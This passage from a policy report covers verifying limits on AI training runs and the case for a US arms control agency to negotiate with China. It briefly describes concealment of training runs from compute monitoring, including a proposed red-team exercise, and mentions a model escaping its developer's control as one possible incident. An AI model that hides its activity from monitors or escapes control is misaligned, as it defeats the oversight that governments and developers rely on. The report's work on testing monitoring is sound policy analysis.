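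Daley first warns that AI inspections carry a severe risk of exposing secrets, because the evidence inspectors need is in the same place as the secrets. He borrows a comparison from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when forbidden work resembles permitted work, and they see more unrelated information when the technology has many other uses. A large AI cluster is easy to see from outside, like a silo, but its chips may be working on medical research, a commercial product or intelligence analysis.

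He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. Even total chip use, tracked over a long period, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's data centers are. A rival could combine the totals with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until it had better AI to analyze them.

Daley therefore wants a system in which the monitored side can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs might let a laboratory prove that a run stayed below the threshold without revealing how it trained the model. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. The agency's experts would have to try to break the system themselves, using repeated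 queries and outside data, before asking American companies to connect to it.

### Judging ambiguous evidence

Engineers can estimate how much cheating a verification system would miss, but whether that makes verification "adequate" is a political judgment. Daley takes this warning from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In the 1963 dispute over on-site inspections, Washington eventually came down to seven a year, but both its number and Khrushchev's were based on how much uncertainty each government would accept, not on seismology.

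The same debate involved a real method of evasion, muffling an underground blast by setting it off in a very large cavity. Opponents of a full test ban assumed the best conditions for a cheater. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a country that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science could not settle which standard to use.

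An AI agreement would raise similar disputes. In the example of the missing chips, a statistician can report that 300 checks leave a 5 percent chance of finding nothing, and that 450 would cut it to about 1 percent. Only political leaders can decide whether the extra checks are worth the information they would reveal. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents at home use the doubt to demand still more access. He suggests testing possible evasions under assumptions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A jointly trusted panel would handle the sensitive cases. These steps would not end political disputes, but they would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close.

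The experts would also have to work fast. If 100,000 chips can finish a training run in 29 days, a quarterly report may arrive after the laboratory has trained the model and copied it. Daley wants continuous reporting during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that begin with closer inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual data should automatically trigger an inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would also help with a problem familiar to ACDA, since no office would have to argue for an accusation that might upset relations with the other country. But it would cause more false alarms, and someone would have to find out whether a missing chip was stolen, broken or misplaced.

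### Revising the rule

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures, which date from 1997, still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed. They put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. Lamberth and Scharre cite an older estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that pace it falls tenfold in two and a half years, so a training threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^25 to keep covering the same abilities. Some models also improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which requires no new training run.

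One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital gives an example from his data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

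Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with other evidence, such as how far AI takes part in developing new systems, and give independent evaluators access to the laboratories. This approach is closer to measuring what governments care about. In an agreement with China, however, it would mean letting a rival's experts test unreleased American models or trusting someone else to test them. Counting operations reveals much less and, though cruder, is probably better for a first agreement, provided that the two sides can change the threshold without negotiating a new treaty.

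### Testing before a treaty

Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for doing this work early. The group gave governments tested methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban before they had agreed on one. The treaty's monitoring system, which drew on those methods, has 337 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

For AI, Daley wants short rounds of testing that participants can revise as they go, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. An American agency could begin without China, for example by asking one team to hide a training run among a data center's ordinary work and another to find it from power and network records. The results would show what the monitoring equipment misses and what sensitive information it reveals, which American negotiators would need to know in any case.

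### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject arms control for AI. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that countries can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector's inventory would look the same in either case. They argue that the competition depends on chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which is suited to inspections or ceilings.

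Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They want the United States to use its control over chips and the machines that make them to deny China advanced AI.

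Much of this argument is persuasive against a cap on what AI can do, but it is weaker against an exchange of warnings. Daley's agreement would not slow American laboratories, so China could not use it to catch up. Inspectors could also check chip time, at least at known sites. Dodge and Hochberg's policy depends on knowing where chips go and who rents them through cloud services. They concede that some chips get past current controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would therefore weaken both their policy and Daley's agreement.

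The objection is still partly right. Chinese cheating would do harm if American officials took the absence of a declaration as proof that nothing was happening, and the United States would have revealed its own schedule in return. Counting training operations also would not show how people use a finished model, and it would miss a capable model that needed little computation because its makers trained it on a stronger model's answers. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, almost certainly trained a model this way.

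The central disagreement is about the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg want to extend it for as long as possible. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have little reason to share warnings, so his bargain makes no sense for the United States if it is confident of such a lead. The bargain becomes worthwhile if a rival could catch up unexpectedly, which is more plausible when companies can train leading models with less computation than outsiders thought necessary.

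### The staff

The work would require data center engineers who can judge what a cluster can do, and machine learning researchers who can recognize a training run and notice when methods become more efficient. It would also need security specialists to test the monitoring devices by attacking them, statisticians to design the checks, and intelligence analysts to compare the results with other sources. Negotiators and lawyers would have to turn this work into rules, and someone would have to explain to senators why a small chance of missing a violation might be acceptable. Some people with these skills already work in other parts of the government.

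Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, about 12 percent of ACDA's old budget in today's money. An agency could afford them if Congress allowed such salaries. Keeping them would be a separate problem. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years. Even if the agency borrowed engineers for short terms, as ACDA did with scientists, it would still need permanent staff who remembered what the other side had said in earlier talks and why earlier tests had failed.

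## Would a separate agency work better than the offices that exist now?

Several US government offices already do parts of the work an AI agreement would require, but no single office is responsible for all of it. The State Department has arms control diplomats, the Commerce and Energy Departments test AI models, and the Treasury led the talks with China in 2026.

### The State Department since July 2025

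The State Department handles arms control through a group of bureaus under the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, whose office is known as "T". In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the two T bureaus that handled arms control and nonproliferation into a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, and moved the department's counterterrorism and anti-narcotics bureaus into the group. The group's fifth bureau, the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, deals with arms sales and military aid.

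Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno testified to the Senate in March 2026 that the Bureau of Emerging Threats leads the State Department's work on AI-related threats to national security (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). The bureau promotes American AI security as an international standard and tries to penalize adversaries who use AI maliciously. It also covers cyberspace, outer space, quantum computing and undersea cables. The arms control bureau is trying to build an AI system that would help verify the ban on biological weapons. None of this work involves negotiating limits on AI or exchanging information about training runs with a rival.

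DiNanno told the senators that arms control was "only one part of my portfolio." His bureaus have a combined budget of $9.1 billion a year, nearly all of it foreign assistance. ACDA's old budget, adjusted for inflation, would be 1.4 percent of that. An under secretary who distributes so much aid to foreign armies and police forces will probably have little time for a technical negotiation about data centers.

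He also considered it progress that the two merged bureaus, which had often disagreed, now work together. Wulf's warning about a department that settles its differences internally applies to that cooperation.

The reorganization came with a plan to cut the department's US-based staff by 15 percent. In *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, Kimball (2025) reported that current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity for arms control. One assistant secretary would replace two and report to an under secretary with more to supervise. Cuts and retirements could also remove specialists on whom other agencies depend. This was a forecast, since Kimball was writing before the changes took effect. The department had already reshuffled these bureaus four times since the late 1990s, and he saw the new plan as part of a long decline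 that began when the department absorbed ACDA.

### Who can test a model, and who can decide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing advanced AI models than any other civilian office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 paper on the coming talks with China, says CAISI has the most expertise of this kind in the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models. These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

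CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The order encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can run classified tests of how well the models can carry out cyberattacks.

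Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone acquire a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks such dangers might be the easiest early subject for technical exchanges with China, because neither government wants third parties to gain such abilities.

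Asia Society calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing models often have no power to make decisions and those who do have it often cannot evaluate a model. A negotiation would need technical evaluation, national security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomacy and political approval, and no agency combines all five. The National Security Agency, for instance, has technical skill and great influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice to open talks with a rival. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order and wants to lead, but its experience is mostly in defending networks.

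This description is broadly convincing, but the gap is narrower in one respect than the term suggests. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, recently used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The department therefore has at least one strong legal power over advanced models, even if CAISI itself has none.

Asia Society also recommends the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability as the "natural home" for the arms control side of the talks, although Rubio had eliminated that bureau in a merger a year earlier. The error does not affect the paper's argument, but it suggests that it is hard to keep track of the responsible office when the department reorganizes so often.

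An agency with ACDA's main features would put negotiators and technical staff under one head who could go to the president. But it would lack the NSA's intelligence, the Commerce Department's control over exports and CAISI's working relationships with AI companies. Unless Congress transferred some of these to the agency, it would be one more office competing for the lead.

### The talks with China as a test

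American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America, so neither government put its arms control officials in charge. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel and the envoy's post ended with the change of president.

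Asia Society blames the failure of the talks mainly on staffing. The State Department and White House generalists who ran them had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. Staffing is probably only part of the explanation, since neither a team of engineers nor a separate agency could have kept the talks going if the new president did not want them. But an agency would have kept its records and some of the people who took part, and the next round could have built on their work.

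During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold another round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials supported the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weak points, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the AI talks grew.

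On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

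Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel in Washington a few days later. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, which the White House said would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what each side would tell the other. On November 10, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

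Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The AsiaOne report mentions no separate session of the new dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

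These results came quickly, and an independent agency might not have matched them. Bessent had the president's confidence, which ACDA's directors often lacked, and his counterpart was a vice premier who sits on the Politburo. If the United States had sent the head of a small arms control agency, China might have responded through its Foreign Ministry, which handles some AI questions through its own arms control officials. Asia Society writes that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the bodies that run Chinese AI policy. A new American agency also would not change the fact that China has no clear counterpart to CAISI. China's AI safety association is a network of institutes and does not itself test models.

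The weaknesses of the autumn agreements are mostly in the preparation. Before two governments open an alert channel, someone has to decide whether it covers a stolen model, a model that escapes its developer's control, or an attack on a power grid by criminals using AI, who answers at night, and how much an alert may reveal about the company involved. The Shenzhen understanding needs similar work on what counts as a "major" operation, and on whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is really involved. In March, DiNanno told the Senate that arms control without verification and enforcement was only "the illusion of security," but in the remarks AsiaOne reported, Bessent described no way to check whether either side complies.

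ACDA's staff did this sort of preparation for the test ban. Asia Society expects that just coordinating the other offices that want a part in the talks will stretch Bessent's small staff. The experience of 2026 is therefore a stronger argument for a permanent expert staff than for a new lead negotiator.

Such a staff would not have settled the dispute over chip restrictions, because only the president can resolve a disagreement between two cabinet members. Bessent had publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

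### Stronger T bureaus

At the October 2021 discussion at George Washington University, Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, argued against a new agency. She wanted "solutions that are not so all-encompassing" and, according to The GW Hatchet, was trying to build up technical capability in the T bureaus.

Two former State Department officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), later made a fuller case for the same approach in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. They defended Rubio's merger, arguing that the real obstacles to arms control are in Moscow and Beijing, and that money and staff matter more than the number of bureaus. They expected the larger T group to have more influence inside the department. If one under secretary controls military aid, police training and help against drug cartels, foreign governments have a reason to listen when he raises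 nonproliferation.

In its last days, the Biden administration took three Indian nuclear organizations off an export control list, although India had not opened them to international inspection. Schwartz and Wier think a more powerful T might have prevented this. They also found that the under secretary's own office was too small. In fiscal year 2024, the next-smallest under secretary's office had almost 50 percent more staff, and the largest had twice as many.

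This option would be faster, since the bureaus already exist. But aid provides little influence over AI, because neither China nor the companies that own the data centers depend on American police training. A stronger T might win more arguments against the department's regional bureaus, but the main disputes over AI are with the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the White House. Schwartz and Wier complain that presidents of both parties have bypassed T by giving important negotiations to special envoys. In 2026 Trump bypassed it again by giving the AI talks to the Treasury.

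The existing offices are also vulnerable to reorganization. In 2025 the State Department reorganized its bureaus without waiting for Congress, and the next secretary could rearrange them again.

### A research establishment

Goodby called for a full agency in January 2021 but suggested something more limited that October. He thought the way forward was "probably" an "arms control and disarmament research establishment, staffed with high quality scientists" who also understood economics.

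This idea has several advantages for AI. The testing that Daley wants done before negotiations is research, so an institute could do it even under a president who had no interest in a treaty. An institute might also attract engineers who would never join a diplomatic service, and it could support whichever department was leading the talks, such as the Treasury or the State Department.

Robert Gallucci, a former ambassador who supported bringing back an arms control agency, worried about a body that only did research. According to the GW Hatchet, he feared it would lower the quality of policy debates and said the national debate "deserves to be robust." ACDA's history gives this worry some support. Graham could vote for the test moratorium in 1993 because he had a seat at the National Security Council. The head of a research institute could have sent a good paper to the meeting, but the departments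 could have ignored it.

### A White House adviser

Goodby and Koplow proposed appointing a special assistant to the president as an interim step while Congress considered a new agency. This is the fastest way to get access, because the president can make the appointment without a new law. An adviser with the president's support could also bring together CAISI, the nuclear laboratories and the Treasury, which none of them can easily do alone. Asia Society hopes a new White House AI "czar" will play a similar role, ideally someone able to work with both industry and government. The previous one, David Sacks, stepped down in March 2026.

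But an adviser has few experts of his own and normally leaves with the president. Kimball reported that Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser in 2025, had moved to shrink the National Security Council significantly. That leaves an adviser with fewer people to call on. The Geneva talks also show the risk of relying on a president's staff, since a White House official led them and the channel did not outlast that administration.

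Of the four options, only a separate agency would have expert staff, a legal right to advise the president, and protection against abolition by a single official. Koplow argued in 2021 that arms control was "not the whole story, but it should be present in all debates." The disadvantage of a separate agency is the time it would take to set up. Congress created ACDA within Kennedy's first year, but Reif expected a revival to take several years, and the new agency would then have to hire people and obtain security clearances before it could do much. An adviser working with a research institute could begin sooner and would give some of the same benefits, but the adviser's post and the institute would both be easier to eliminate.

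### Prospects in Congress

Congress would have to pass a statute to create a separate agency, and arms control has had few champions there. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Library of Congress, said at the 2021 discussion, "The number of members who pay attention is very small." She added that members no longer kept expert staff on the subject as they had when arms control was a continuous process.

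Her remarks were about nuclear weapons. AI now gets much more attention, but most of it goes to domestic regulation. The three main AI bills of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. That regulator could narrow the expertise-authority gap at home. It would also help a negotiator, because a government cannot promise to declare training runs unless it can make companies report them. But negotiating with China is a different job from regulating companies, and a regulator would need a clear mandate, diplomats and access to intelligence to do it.

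The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of Congress. The Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published Schwartz and Wier's article, said Democrats have "the gavel and the purse" while the executive branch still controls most of foreign policy. They can hold hearings on the AI talks and fund CAISI or the T bureaus. A new agency would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. At Shenzhen he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so he is unlikely to want an agency to negotiate them.

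Congress could try to attach the agency to a spending bill that the president needs, which is how it passed the law abolishing ACDA in 1998. That would require leaders willing to bargain for the agency, as Helms was to get rid of ACDA. A smaller step would be to write the duties of the T bureaus into law. Schwartz and Wier wanted the administration to codify its plans for security assistance. Congress could also write a technical staff for AI agreements into the law, so that later secretaries could not dissolve it on their own.
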